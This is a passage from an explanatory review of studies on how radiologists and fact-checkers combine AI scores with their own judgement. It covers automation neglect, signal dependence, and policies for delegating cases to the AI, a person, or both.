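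|---|---|---|---|
| No dependence between the AI score and their own signal | 0.26 | 0.88 | 3.25 |
| Dependence for the finding in question | 0.25 | 1.00 | 32.22 |
| Dependence across all findings | 0.53 | 1.02 | 29.27 |

The first version fits far better than the other two, and the difference is statistically significant (p < 0.001). In all three versions, *b* is well below *d*. The radiologists therefore seem to have given the AI's evidence too little weight and wrongly treated it as independent of their own.

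The researchers had not registered this comparison in advance, but the ranking was the same in other data from the experiment. When they included all the findings with an AI score, the first version had a J-statistic of 7.36, compared with about 32 for each of the others. It also ranked first when radiologists judged only whether the X-ray was abnormal. A different statistical method, which doesn't require choosing how to weigh the conditions, also ranked the first version highest and gave the same weights.

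The second and third versions need an estimate of the correct likelihood ratio. To get one, Agarwal and colleagues use the earlier assumption that, once the true class is known, a radiologist's probabilities for all the findings capture everything the private signal and the AI score have in common. If that is false, two radiologists who give the same probabilities for different reasons should react differently to the AI score, and the method would count part of that difference as error.

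### A test by direction

The theory of signal-dependence neglect also predicts for which patients the AI will help. For each case in designs 2 and 3, Agarwal and colleagues compared the correct log-likelihood ratio with the one a radiologist would use if they assumed independence. In about a quarter of cases, assuming independence moves the radiologist in the right direction and not too far, so AI should help. In about half, it moves them in the right direction but too far, so AI may help or hurt. In the remaining 22.5%, it moves them in the wrong direction, as in the worked example, so AI should hurt.

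The table shows the effect of the AI scores on the deviation from the diagnostic standard, where a negative number is an improvement:

| Move if the radiologist assumes independence | Share of cases | Observed effect | Correct combination | Automation neglect only | Both errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too large | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 | −0.143 | −0.018 |
| Right direction, too large | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 | −0.008 | +0.001 |
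| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 | −0.060 | +0.023 |

The bottom row is the most informative because only the model with both errors predicts its result. Someone who combined correctly, or who only underweighted the AI, would have improved in these cases, but the radiologists got worse. Weighted by the number of cases, the observed effects add up to +0.002, so the average effect of the AI scores was close to zero. A correct combination would have reduced the deviation by about 0.077, roughly a third of its level without AI.

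The model with both errors correctly predicts the direction of each change but not its size. In the top row, it predicts a much smaller improvement than the radiologists achieved, and the model with automation neglect alone comes closer. As in the earlier comparison of confident and unsure radiologists, chance may also explain some of the differences between the groups, because the researchers sorted cases partly by the reports without AI.

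The result for uncertain scores doesn't have this weakness. Of the versions that Agarwal and colleagues plot, only the one with both errors reproduces the radiologists' tendency to raise their probabilities when the AI score was between 0.2 and 0.6.

The radiologists lowered their probabilities when the AI was confident that a finding was absent. This counts against the possibility that they were simply reluctant to rule anything out, perhaps because they feared being sued. A radiologist with that reluctance might report the higher of their own probability and the AI's, but this rule would never lower a probability.

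### Doubts about the weights

The evidence for automation neglect is weaker than the gap between 0.26 and 0.88 suggests. The radiologists' probabilities were too high on average, and the equation does not correct for this. When Agarwal and colleagues first recalibrated the unaided reports to match actual frequencies, the weights in the best-fitting version became 0.60 for the AI's evidence and 0.64 for the radiologists' own. These nearly equal weights, both well below 1, suggest that the radiologists hardly favored their own signal over the AI's and mainly drew conclusions that were too weak from both. The evidence for signal-dependence neglect is firmer, because the version without an allowance for dependence still fits much better than the others after recalibration.

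AI scores that were too high could also explain part of the pattern. In design 1, the AI scores averaged about 0.31, while only about 15% of cases for the two main findings were positive by the diagnostic standard. If the scores were too high, a score of 0.3 may have been evidence against a finding. A radiologist who took it at face value would have raised their probability when they should have lowered it, even if the AI score and their own signal were independent. At uncertain scores, this mistake would look a lot like signal-dependence neglect, but it would be much simpler to fix, because the hospital could recalibrate the AI.

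The fitted weights also describe radiologists as a group. Estimates for individual radiologists vary, and 48% of the radiologists got closer to the diagnostic standard on average with the AI. Martin examines whether radiologists who know their own accuracy benefit more, which is plausible because people need to know how reliable their own signal is to weigh it properly. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose gap between average confidence and accuracy was one standard deviation smaller gained about 0.5 percentage points more accuracy from the AI, which is about as large as the average gain for all radiologists. However, the relationship was weaker and no longer statistically significant with a finer measure of calibration, and it doesn't show that teaching radiologists about their own accuracy would help. Misjudging one's own accuracy may matter more in other work, such as fact-checking,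 where Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky find that overconfidence is an important reason why people underuse the AI.

### Is the equation the right shape?

Grether's equation assumes that people shift their log-odds by the same amount regardless of what they believed before. This seems to be a reasonable approximation for the radiologists. Adding squared terms, which let the size of the shift vary, barely changed the combinations of evidence at which they would switch from no follow-up to follow-up. In an early version of the radiology paper, the equation with signal-dependence neglect also predicted the reports better than 11 other models.

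*Learning from an Unknown DGP* reports an experiment in which 377 people judged from photographs whether someone was over 21. They gave a probability, saw an AI recommendation and could then revise their answer. The recommendation was only "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", with no probability attached. Fitting Grether's equation to 60,252 pairs of answers gives a weight of 0.51 on the AI's evidence and 0.78 on the person's own. Giving the AI's evidence less weight than one's own is called automation neglect. People's accuracy rose from 62% to 66% after they saw the recommendation, but the AI was right 76% of the time.

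The equation doesn't describe how people reached these answers. In 79% of cases, they didn't change their probability. They rarely changed it when the AI agreed with them, and they changed it most when the AI contradicted a strong belief. Among participants who had put the probability of "over 21" at 10% or less, the average rose from 2.5% to 32% when the AI disagreed. The fitted equation predicts a rise to only about 10% for someone who starts at 2.5%.

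A rule called weighted inertial updating comes much closer. Under this rule, people who already agree with the recommendation keep their probability. The others take a weighted average of their own probability and 50%, which is the nearest probability that doesn't contradict the AI. With the fitted weight of 0.44 on one's own probability, someone at 2.5% moves to 0.44 × 2.5% + 0.56 × 50%, or 29%. This rule predicted new answers better than Grether's equation did, and so did a rule that always averages a person's probability with a fixed target for each recommendation.

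Half of the participants were told how often the AI's recommendations were right for people over 21 and for people under 21, but they updated their beliefs in much the same way as the others.

These results show that a fitted *b* below *d* needn't mean that people apply a constant discount to everything the AI reports. The average may combine many cases where people ignore the AI with a few where they give in to it. The results don't overturn the radiology estimates, though, because people who see only a recommendation, rather than a probability, have to guess how strong the evidence is.

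### When misuse outweighs the AI's value

Amin and colleagues put the AI's usefulness and people's mistakes into a single equation:

realized gain from the AI = marginal value of the AI − penalty for misuse

The marginal value is calculated, as before, as if the person combines the AI's prediction with their own information correctly. The penalty is the average distance between the person's answer and the correct answer, measured with the same loss function. If the penalty is larger than the marginal value, the person would do better without the AI.

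In the worked example, a radiologist who ignored the AI would report 25% for the 74 patients, and the correct answer was 19%. Under squared error, the AI's marginal value for these patients is the squared difference between those two probabilities, about 0.004. A radiologist with the fitted weights reports 30%, which is 11 points from the correct answer and gives a penalty of about 0.013. The realized gain is the marginal value minus this penalty, about −0.010 after rounding, so the AI made the reported probability worse.

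But the decision was the same with and without the AI, so the decision loss didn't change. The identity holds for squared error and a family of similar measures, including the log loss that programmers often use to train classifiers. It doesn't hold for the loss from wrong classifications, because an answer that is far from correct adds nothing to that loss if it is on the right side of the threshold.

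To see when the penalty dominates, Amin and colleagues return to their model in which the person and the AI each average a set of cues about some quantity. They now assume that the person ignores any overlap between these cues but otherwise weighs both sources correctly. The person's expected squared error with the AI is

1/*T* + 2λτ_A/*T*², where *T* = τ_0 + τ_H + τ_A

As before, λ is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has, and the τs are the precisions of the prior, the person's signal and the AI's signal. The first term, 1/*T*, is the error the person would have if no cues overlapped, and the second term is the error that the overlap adds. A person who ignores the overlap believes their error is only the first term, so they are overconfident as well as less accurate.

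Suppose the prior has a precision of 1, and the person and the AI each have a precision of 2. The last column shows what happens if the person also gives the AI only 26% of the weight it would deserve if no cues overlapped:

| Overlap | Marginal value of the AI | Penalty for ignoring the overlap | Realized gain | Realized gain if the person also underweights the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.133 | 0 | 0.133 | 0.080 |
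| 0.5 | 0.061 | 0.007 | 0.053 | 0.038 |
| 0.8 | 0.023 | 0.018 | 0.005 | 0.013 |
| 0.9 | 0.011 | 0.022 | −0.011 | 0.005 |

As the AI's information overlaps more with the person's, the AI adds less that is new and the person double-counts more of what they already know. At an overlap of 0.9, the AI's advice makes the person's classifications worse, even though the AI performs as well as the person. Underweighting the AI leads to more errors when overlap is low, but at 0.8 and 0.9 it helps by reducing double counting.

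### Low, middle and high overlap

The realized gain also depends on how good the AI is. Amin and colleagues find three patterns as the AI improves while the overlap and the person's skill stay the same.

If the person already knows fewer than half of the AI's cues, even a weak AI helps. The person with the AI does better than either alone until the AI becomes so good that counting the shared cues twice does more harm than the person's extra information does good. Beyond that point, the AI does better alone.

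If the overlap between the AI's information and the person's is somewhat above one half, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, because it adds little new information and repeats a lot of what the person already knows. The person should work alone until the AI reaches a certain precision. Above that level, the two do best together, and above a second, higher level, the AI should decide alone.

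At very high overlap, the person with the AI is never the best choice. The person should decide alone as long as they are more precise than the AI, and the AI should decide alone once it overtakes them. The boundary between the middle and high patterns is

1/2 + τ_H / (2(τ_0 + τ_H))

With a prior precision of 1 and a person's precision of 2, this is 0.83. For that person, the best decision-maker at different levels of AI precision would be:

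| Overlap | Person alone | Person with the AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Never | Below 3.6 | Above 3.6 |
| 0.7 | Below 1.2 | From 1.2 to 2.3 | Above 2.3 |
| 0.9 | Below 2 | Never | Above 2 |

At an overlap of 0.7, an AI has to be more than half as precise as the person to help, and once it is about 15% more precise than the person, combining the two is no longer the best option. A hospital that finds that an early version of an AI makes doctors worse might therefore be wrong to give up on it, but the period in which doctors and the AI do best together could be short.

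These thresholds apply to someone who gives the AI its full weight and ignores the overlap. The radiologists gave the AI much less weight, so the table doesn't show where they would fall. The table is also limited to forecasts of a quantity under squared error, and nobody has measured the overlap coefficient for radiologists and their AI.

### Does a better AI always end up alone?

With every pattern of error, the AI alone eventually does better than a person using it. Amin and colleagues call automation inevitable as AI improves, provided that people don't get better at using it. A person who combined correctly would never do worse than the AI alone. The case for removing people therefore depends on their mistakes in combining, and anyone who learned to allow for the overlap between their information and the AI's would remain useful for longer.

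The conclusion also depends on the AI having enough cues to learn from. Suppose the overlap is 0.4 and the person's 300 cues give them a precision of 2. The AI would need about 540 cues to reach the automation threshold of 3.6. If it can access only 400, because the rest are things like a patient's manner in the consulting room, it can't reach the threshold. The person with the AI then remains the best choice, even though the person never stops double counting.

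There is little evidence that people get better at combining just by repeating the task. The radiologists were no better at using the scores after four sessions, and in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* people responded to the AI in the same way throughout 160 rounds. But neither experiment was designed to train people, and they may change more over years of real work. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* finds that radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive results for blood clots in the lungs at first and 12% by the second year. The lower rate doesn't show that they had become better at combining the AI's results with their own information, because a radiologist who accepted every result would reject 0% and add nothing to the AI.

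## Which cases go to the AI, the radiologist or both

Even if radiologists keep making the same mistakes with AI scores, a hospital can choose which cases they read and whether they see the score. Agarwal and colleagues treat this as a problem of minimizing costs. The AI scores every case first, at practically no cost. A delegation policy then uses the score to send the case to the AI alone, to a radiologist alone, or to a radiologist who sees the score. The best choice at each score is the one with the lowest total cost:

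total cost = dollar cost of a missed case × expected decision loss + cost of the radiologist's time

Decision loss is measured in missed cases here, so a needless follow-up that is half as bad as a missed case counts as 0.5. The time cost is zero if the AI decides alone. It is the same for a radiologist with or without the AI's score, because the score barely changed how long a reading took.

### When a reading is worth its cost

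A radiologist who combines correctly should always see the score, since it costs nothing to show and can't make their decisions worse on average. The only remaining choice is between this radiologist and the AI alone. The radiologist should read the case if

dollar cost of a missed case × (loss of the AI alone − loss of the radiologist with the score) > cost of the radiologist's time

The difference in brackets is the marginal value of the private signal among cases with that score. It is zero if nothing the radiologist might find would change the decision.

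Suppose a false positive and a false negative cost the same, and a reading costs $10. The radiologist's reading is a yes or no that is right for 80% of patients with the disease and 80% of those without it. Among patients with the same disease status, the reading is independent of the AI score.

Of 100 patients with a score of 0.6, 60 would have the disease. The AI alone would treat all 100 and make 40 errors. The radiologist's reading would be positive for 48 of the 60 patients who have the disease and for 8 of the 40 who don't. Treating only those 56 patients would leave 12 missed cases and 8 needless treatments. The readings would cost $1,000 and prevent 20 errors, which is $50 per error prevented.

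For 100 patients with a score of 0.9, the readings prevent no errors. The readings are negative for 26 patients, but 18 of those 26 have the disease, so a radiologist who combines the score and the reading correctly would still treat all 100.

At a score of *x*, the AI alone is right with probability max(*x*, 1 − *x*), and the radiologist with the score is right with probability max(*x*, 1 − *x*, 0.8). A reading is therefore worthwhile if

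cost of an error × (0.8 − max(*x*, 1 − *x*)) > $10

If an error costs $100, the reading has to raise accuracy by more than 10 percentage points to be worth paying for, which happens only for scores between 0.3 and 0.7. If an error costs $10,000, a gain of 0.1 points is enough, and the range widens to about 0.2 to 0.8. Even costlier errors wouldn't widen it further, because the reading never changes the decision outside that range.

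The range shifts if the two errors have different costs. This table gives the scores at which a radiologist should read the case:

| Cost of a missed case | If a false positive costs the same | If a false positive costs half as much |
|---|---|---|
| $30 | None | None |
| $100 | 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.22 to 0.50 |
| $1,000 | 0.21 to 0.79 | 0.12 to 0.65 |
| $10,000 | 0.20 to 0.80 | 0.11 to 0.67 |

When a false positive costs half as much as a missed case, the threshold for treatment is one third, so the doubtful cases are those with scores near that. A patient with a score of 0.6 is fairly clearly above the threshold, and a $10 reading by the radiologist isn't worthwhile if a missed case costs $100.

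In this example, radiologists follow their own reading whenever they get a case, so the score affects which cases they get but not what they decide. That changes if some readings are clearer than others. Suppose half the readings are clear and right 95% of the time, and the other half are unclear and right 65% of the time. The average is still 80%. At a score of 0.7, a radiologist who combines the score and the reading correctly follows the clear readings, goes with the AI on the rest, and is right 82.5% of the time. A radiologist who didn't see the score and always followed their own reading would be right 80% of the time.

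Clear readings also make consulting the radiologist worthwhile more often. With an error cost of $100, the range for consulting grows from 0.3–0.7 to 0.25–0.75, and with $10,000 it grows to about 0.05–0.95. When errors are very costly, the range depends on the strongest evidence a radiologist might find, so average accuracy is a poor guide to it.

### When people combine badly

Sending a case to a radiologist without the score makes sense only if the score would lead them astray, which the radiologists' errors in combining make possible. Here is a made-up example of how often each option is right:

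| AI score | AI alone | Radiologist alone | Radiologist with the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 80% | 76% |

At 0.1, the score helps the radiologist, but the AI alone does better and costs nothing. At 0.5, the score does harm, so the radiologist should work without it. Giving the radiologist the score is never the best choice.

In the experiment, when the AI score was below 0.2, the AI alone was generally closer to the diagnostic standard than radiologists who saw the score. When the AI was uncertain, radiologists tended to do better than the AI, and to do best without its score. Few patients had scores above 0.8, so the comparison is unreliable there.

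### What the radiology data imply

To turn this pattern into a policy, Agarwal and colleagues needed to know how bad a false positive is relative to a false negative. They inferred this by comparing the probabilities radiologists reported with whether they recommended treatment or follow-up. For example, a radiologist who recommends follow-up half the time when reporting a probability of one third behaves as if a false positive were half as bad as a false negative.

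One half was also the median for the two main findings, but the radiologists disagreed a lot. A quarter of the estimates were below 0.27, which implies acting at a probability of about 21% or less, and another quarter were above 1.26, which implies waiting until the probability is at least 56%. A hospital that adopted one of these more extreme views would get a different policy.

The researchers set the cost of a reading at $10, about what they paid per patient. They didn't know the dollar cost of a missed case, so they solved the problem for a wide range of values. To estimate the decision loss of each option, they averaged its loss for each patient and then smoothed these averages across patients with similar AI scores. The results below are for airspace opacity:

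| | If radiologists combined correctly | With their observed behavior |
|---|---|---|
| A missed case costs less than $100 | The AI decides almost every case | The AI decides almost every case |
| A missed case costs much more | Radiologists with the score take a rapidly growing share, but the AI still decides 21% of cases at $10,000 | Radiologists take at most 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the score |

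The AI keeps some cases in both columns, but for different reasons. If radiologists correctly combined the AI's score with their own information, having them read every case would never increase the decision loss. The AI would keep 21% of cases at $10,000 only because a radiologist would reach the same decision, so a reading would waste $10. With the radiologists' observed behavior, the AI keeps about half of the cases even when a missed case is so costly that reading time hardly matters, because its decisions have a lower expected loss than the radiologists', whether or not they see the score.

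Radiologists would have more work if they used the AI's score better. At $10,000 per missed case, they would handle 79% of cases if they correctly combined the score with their own information, compared with at most 51% given how they actually combine the two. The policy for assigning cases could therefore become outdated if training improved how they do this.

The results were similar for cardiomediastinal abnormality, the other main finding. They also barely changed when the researchers priced reading time at $3.60 per minute and let it vary with the AI score and whether the radiologist saw that score.

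### Time and decision loss

A hospital that doesn't want to put a dollar value on a missed diagnosis can instead look at what it would gain for each amount of radiologist time. Each assumed cost of a missed case leads to a policy with an average reading time and an average decision loss. Plotting these pairs gives the loss-time frontier, which shows the lowest loss that any policy of this kind can achieve for a given amount of time.

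At one end of the frontier, the AI decides every case and radiologists spend no time. As radiologists spend more time, they first read the cases where a reading prevents the most loss, and each additional minute brings a smaller benefit. The frontier ends where another reading would no longer reduce the loss.

For airspace opacity, a radiologist who reads every case without the score takes 2.8 minutes per patient. The decision loss is about 12.4 per 100 cases, equivalent to missing 12.4 patients with the finding. Never recommending follow-up would not be much worse. Its loss would be about 16 per 100 cases, because roughly 16% of the cases had an airspace opacity.

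The policy with the lowest loss on the frontier improves on this and also saves $4.90 of radiologist time per patient, because about 49% of patients no longer need a $10 reading. The gains over radiologists who see the score for every case are similar. A hospital could make better decisions and lower its costs at the same time, because its starting point is well above the frontier. Once it reached the frontier, it could save more time only by accepting a higher loss.

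Ahsen, Ayvaci and colleagues also favor dividing the work. In *Economics of AI and human task sharing for decision making*, they use a decision model to compare three strategies for breast cancer screening. According to the University of Illinois, where Ahsen is a professor, they found that sharing tasks strategically is more valuable than replacing people and could cut costs by up to 30%.

### What the policy leaves out

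The radiology calculation considers one finding at a time, but a radiologist normally examines the whole X-ray. If the AI handles airspace opacity and the radiologist still has to check the heart, the hospital saves little or no time. If the AI could take half of the patients for each of eight findings, and these halves were independent, only one patient in 256 would need no reading by a radiologist. The halves would actually overlap more than this, since a clearly healthy patient would have low scores for most findings. Agarwal and colleagues consider their approach best suited to cases where the referring doctor has one particular finding in mind.

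The AI's share of cases also depends on the diagnostic standard. The AI did less well when judged against the other participants' pooled judgement, so a policy based on that standard would probably leave more cases to people. The gains may also be overstated, because the policy chooses the best of three noisy estimates at each score, and that estimate will sometimes be the best only by chance. Smoothing across patients reduces this problem, but a hospital should still test the policy on new patients.

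Another assumption is that radiologists would behave the same way under the new policy. In the experiment, they read a mix of easy and hard cases. If they received only cases that the AI found difficult, they might infer something from being asked to read a case, or change how hard they work. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky allow for such responses in their study of fact-checking. They also find that once the AI decides the cases it is confident about, showing people its predictions for the remaining cases adds negligible benefit.

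The policy also ignores everything except the AI score, which can be wasteful. Suppose 100 patients have a score of 0.5. Half have a detailed clinical note, and radiologists are right about these patients 90% of the time. The other half have a one-word note, and radiologists are right about them 60% of the time. An error costs $50 and a reading costs $10. On average, a reading raises accuracy from 50% to 75%, which is worth $12.50, so the policy sends all 100 patients to radiologists, for a net benefit of $2.50 per patient.

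But the readings with a one-word note are worth only $5 each, less than they cost. A policy that sends only the patients with detailed notes to radiologists has a net benefit of $10 for each of those 50 patients, or $5 averaged over all 100, which doubles the net benefit. The AI can apply this policy using only the length of the notes. Knowing which radiologist is available could help in the same way, because some are much more accurate than others.

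### Predicting who will be wrong

Computer scientists have developed policies that assign cases using more than the algorithm's score. In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) point out that comparing an algorithm's average accuracy with a doctor's is only enough to decide whether to automate all cases or none. They propose estimating how likely the doctor and the algorithm each are to be wrong on each case, and giving the algorithm the cases where its advantage is largest.

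The researchers tested dividing cases between doctors and an algorithm, using photographs of the back of the eye. Doctors use these photographs to detect diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. The task was to decide whether a patient needed to see a specialist. The researchers treated a grade that several doctors had agreed on after discussion as the correct answer. Individual doctors were wrong about 5.5% of the time and the algorithm about 4%. Dividing the images between them reduced the error rate to about 3.5%.

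Part of the gain came from the approximately 5% of images on which doctors were less likely to be wrong than the algorithm. The rest came from using doctors' freed time for second opinions on other images. If 1,000 images each get one doctor's opinion and the algorithm takes over 500 of them, the other 500 can get two opinions each at no extra cost. In the radiology calculation, the hospital saves that money instead. Spending some of it on second opinions for difficult X-rays might reduce the loss further.

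Raghu and colleagues also tried a simpler rule that uses only the algorithm's uncertainty, measured as *x*(1 − *x*), where *x* is the algorithm's score. The uncertainty is 0.25 for a score of 0.5 and about 0.05 for a score of 0.95. Giving the algorithm the images with the lowest uncertainty and doctors the rest worked better than giving all the images to either one. With this rule, they could find 35% of the images on which the algorithm made no errors. Predicting the doctors' and the algorithm's errors separately raised this to 44%. If the pattern holds for new patients, a hospital that considers an AI's mistakes much worse than a doctor's could therefore still automate a large share of the images.

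The doctors' predicted errors matter because a case that is hard for the algorithm may be just as hard for a doctor. Sending it to a doctor then takes up the doctor's time without improving the diagnosis. When the researchers divided the images according to the actual error rates, which a hospital wouldn't know in advance, they got much better results than with the predicted rates. They concluded that learning to predict errors might improve results more than making the algorithm's diagnoses slightly more accurate.

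### Learning to defer

An algorithm can also learn to make predictions and to hand over cases at the same time. This approach is called learning to defer. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that if both kinds of error are equally bad and the expert's time is free, the best rule is to defer when

chance that the AI's best guess is right ≤ chance that the expert is right

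Both chances depend on all the case data the AI has, such as the whole X-ray. The expert may also have information that the AI lacks. The AI can learn from past decisions which kinds of X-rays the expert tends to get right, without identifying that information.

The obvious way to assign cases is to train one model to classify them and another to predict when the radiologist is right, then compare the two probabilities. This works if both models are good enough, but it can waste a limited model's abilities. Suppose a simple AI can learn to read either children's or adults' X-rays well, but not both. If it is trained on all patients without regard to the radiologist, it will be mediocre at both. If the radiologist is excellent with adults, the AI should instead be trained to specialize in children, and the adults should go to the radiologist.

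Mozannar and Sontag train one model both to classify cases and to decide which ones to leave to the expert, by adding "defer" to its possible answers. Training rewards the model for choosing the correct class and for deferring on cases that the expert classified correctly. Mozannar and Sontag prove that with enough data and a flexible enough model, this method leads to the best rule for classifying and deferring.

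In 200 simulations with two groups of cases, one of which suited the expert, a version of this method was on average 6.4 percentage points more accurate than comparing the two probabilities. On a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, the advantage was about one point, but it grew to nearly eight points when the models were trained on only 2,000 photographs. With an expert simulated from real people's labels, the combined accuracy was 96.3% with this method and 95.1% with comparing the probabilities, while the expert alone was right 95.2% of the time.

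Deferral can also be unfair to some groups in ways that are hard to predict from the AI or the human alone. Mozannar and Sontag studied a classifier for offensive tweets whose rate of wrongly flagging tweets was 22.6 percentage points higher for African-American English than for other tweets. The gap was 3 points for a simulated expert who was equally accurate for both groups, but it rose to 44.9 points when they combined the classifier and the expert by comparing probabilities. A hospital would therefore have to check the whole system's errors for each group of patients, even if it had already checked the AI and the radiologists separately.

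Most of these experts were simulations, including those in Mozannar and Sontag's tests on chest X-rays. Simulated experts don't get tired or work differently when they receive only hard cases. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) studies systems that keep learning as the available experts and their skills change. In one test with three experts based on groups of human annotators, the system learned to send images to more suitable experts, while a simpler rule chose among them at random. Such a system could help a hospital whose staff changes from shift to shift, but this result doesn't show how people respond to being chosen.

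### When neither side has the whole answer

Learning to defer normally gives each case to either the person or the AI, so it can't combine their information. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which this greatly reduces accuracy. A patient belongs to one of four classes, depending on two yes-or-no facts. The AI has one fact, perhaps from the vital signs, and the doctor has the other from talking to the patient. Each can narrow the answer down to two classes but then has to guess, so each is right half the time. Any rule for choosing between them is also right half the time, whereas someone with both facts would always be right.

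Ruling out combined decisions would worsen results only slightly given how the radiologists actually behaved, because few cases were best decided by a radiologist who saw the AI's score. It would worsen them a lot for people who correctly combine the score with their own information.

Pugnana and colleagues instead let the AI request information from a person, which a second model combines with the original data. The person might supply a prediction, a test result or a whole medical report. If the budget allows requests for 20% of cases, the best policy is to rank the cases by how much the information should reduce the expected loss and request it for the top 20%. This is similar to the condition for a worthwhile reading, except that the budget, rather than a price of $10, determines how large the reduction has to be.

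*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match to the three options in radiology. Its system chooses both which expert decides and what extra information that expert receives. It should give an expert advice only if the advice reduces the expected loss by more than the penalty for obtaining it. That penalty is close to zero for an AI score, so the rule would be to show the radiologist the score whenever it improves their decisions on average, and to withhold it otherwise.

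Advice can fail this test even if it corrects many mistakes. Montreuil and colleagues give an example that could describe a radiologist. Suppose a radiologist is wrong in 20% of cases without the score. With it, they are still wrong in 60% of those cases, and they also get wrong 10% of the cases they would have got right. The score corrects 8 errors per 100 cases and causes 8 new ones, so the error rate stays at 20%. A system that could predict where the score would help would show it only in those cases.

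To learn when showing the AI's score helps, the system needs the same expert's decisions with and without it. These are easy to get from a computer program, which can be run twice, but a radiologist who has seen a score can't go back to judging the case without it. A hospital could instead show scores for a random half of its cases and compare the results, but it would need many more cases.

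## How much of the AI's assessment to show

A hospital that shows radiologists the AI's assessment could show the exact score, a rounded one, a red, yellow or green light, or just a yes or no. A disclosure policy is a rule for what to show. It can treat different scores differently, for example by showing only those close to 0 or 1. There are infinitely many such policies, so nobody can test them all. In the August 2026 version of their fact-checking study, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky instead measure a single curve and use it to predict how well any policy would work.

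### One curve for every policy

The curve V(x) is the share of cases people classify correctly when they see a calibrated score of *x*. It reflects what people know, the mistakes they make and how hard they work, so the researchers don't have to model these separately.

In the fact-checking experiment, people judged whether statements were true. V was about 67% at a score of 0.33, 62% at 0.5 and 69% at 0.69. Suppose the AI gives half of a batch of statements a score of 0.33 and the other half 0.69. People who see these scores will be right about 68% of the time. If the AI tells them only that 51% of the batch is true, they'll be right about 62% of the time, so hiding the scores lowers their accuracy by about six percentage points.

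Hiding the scores lowers accuracy here because V is convex, so a straight line between any two points on the curve never runs below it. People who see only an average score have an accuracy equal to the height of the curve at that average, while those who see the exact scores have an accuracy equal to the height of the line at the same point. If V is convex everywhere, showing the exact score is at least as good as showing any calibrated summary of it. This always holds for people who correctly combine the score with conditionally independent information and whose effort doesn't change, because extra information can't hurt them.

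V can also have other shapes. Suppose people check a statement carefully only if the AI is unsure, so that they're right 80% of the time at a score of 0.5 but only 70% of the time at 0.3 and 0.7. If half the statements in a batch score 0.3 and half score 0.7, people are right 80% of the time when shown only the average of 0.5, but 70% of the time when shown the exact scores.

The designer can also let the AI decide some cases. At a score of *x*, the AI alone is right with probability max(*x*, 1 − *x*), so

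best accuracy at score *x* = max(V(*x*), *x*, 1 − *x*)

People who correctly combine the AI's assessment with their own information are never less accurate than the AI alone, so automating their decisions could save time but not improve accuracy. If V is convex, the best policy is to let the AI decide wherever V(*x*) is below max(*x*, 1 − *x*) and show people the exact score everywhere else.

Researchers can estimate V by showing people exact scores and recording how often those people are right at each score, without running a separate experiment for each policy.

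### When only the number matters

The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability the AI's message conveys, not on its wording or on the uncertainty behind that probability. "70% likely" and "probably true" must have the same effect if both mean 0.7. People must also be as accurate when the AI reports that its score is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9 as when it reports 0.7.

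Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky show that the assumption holds for people who correctly combine the AI score with their own information, as long as the two are conditionally independent. It can also hold for people who make mistakes, such as always giving the AI's evidence half the weight it deserves, and for people who choose how hard to work after seeing the score, if only the score affects that choice.

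It usually fails when the person's information depends on the AI's. In the extreme case, the person's own judgement always matches the AI's score. If the AI scores a statement 0.5 and reports that score, the person is unsure and is right half the time. But suppose half the statements in a batch are true, and the AI scores each true one 1 and each false one 0 but reports only the average, 0.5. The person is then certain about every statement and always right, even though the AI reported the same number.

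The assumption is therefore more plausible for fact-checking, where human and AI assessments are only weakly related, than for radiology.

One advantage of the method is that it accounts for how people respond to the AI's sorting of cases. The delegation policies for radiology treat those responses as fixed. Suppose the AI classifies every statement with a score above 0.58 as true and leaves the rest to people without showing them the scores. In the full collection, 65% of statements are true, but the share is lower among those left to people. People who know this will be more willing to answer "false". V predicts that they would classify 65.3% of these statements correctly. It would predict only 61.2% if it used people's accuracy on the same statements when shown in an unsorted mix.

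### Five policies for fact-checkers

In July 2024, the researchers recruited an online sample of 1,501 people that roughly matched US adults in age, sex and ethnicity. Each person judged 30 of 41,969 statements that other people had written from Wikipedia pages and labeled as true or false. For each statement, participants saw the AI score and set a slider to the probability that the statement was true. They could search the web, and they reported using outside sources for 64% of the statements. They earned 35 cents for each correct classification, and more accurate probabilities raised their chance of winning another $20.

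The AI was GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, and it had no internet access. The researchers asked it whether each statement was true or false and compared the probabilities it assigned to "true" and "false" as the start of its answer. They then calibrated the resulting scores by sorting them into 200 groups and replacing each score with the share of true statements in its group.

Participants were right 73.5% of the time, and copying the AI would have given 73.3%, but the difference depended heavily on the AI's score. At a score of 0.5, people were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for the AI. When the score was below 0.33 or above 0.69, they would have done better to copy the AI. V was also approximately convex. The best policy was therefore to let the AI decide in those cases, and otherwise to show people the exact score and let them decide.

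The researchers then tested this policy and four others on new people. On August 20, 2024, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2024), in *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*, registered the five policies and their cut-offs. This matters because they couldn't adjust the policies after seeing the results. In September, 2,000 new participants judged 40 statements each, eight under each policy:

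| Who decides | What people see | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People from 0.33 to 0.69, the AI elsewhere | The exact score | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| People from 0.40 to 0.67, the AI elsewhere | Only that 57% of these statements are true | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People | The exact score | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People | One of three scores: 0.24, 0.57 or 0.81 | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People | Only that 65% of all statements are true | 67.3% | 68.9% |

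The "prediction" in the third row is the accuracy from July, when people worked under that same policy. The lower accuracy in September therefore isn't evidence against the assumption behind V. It may be due to small differences between the two experiments, such as the larger number of statements per person.

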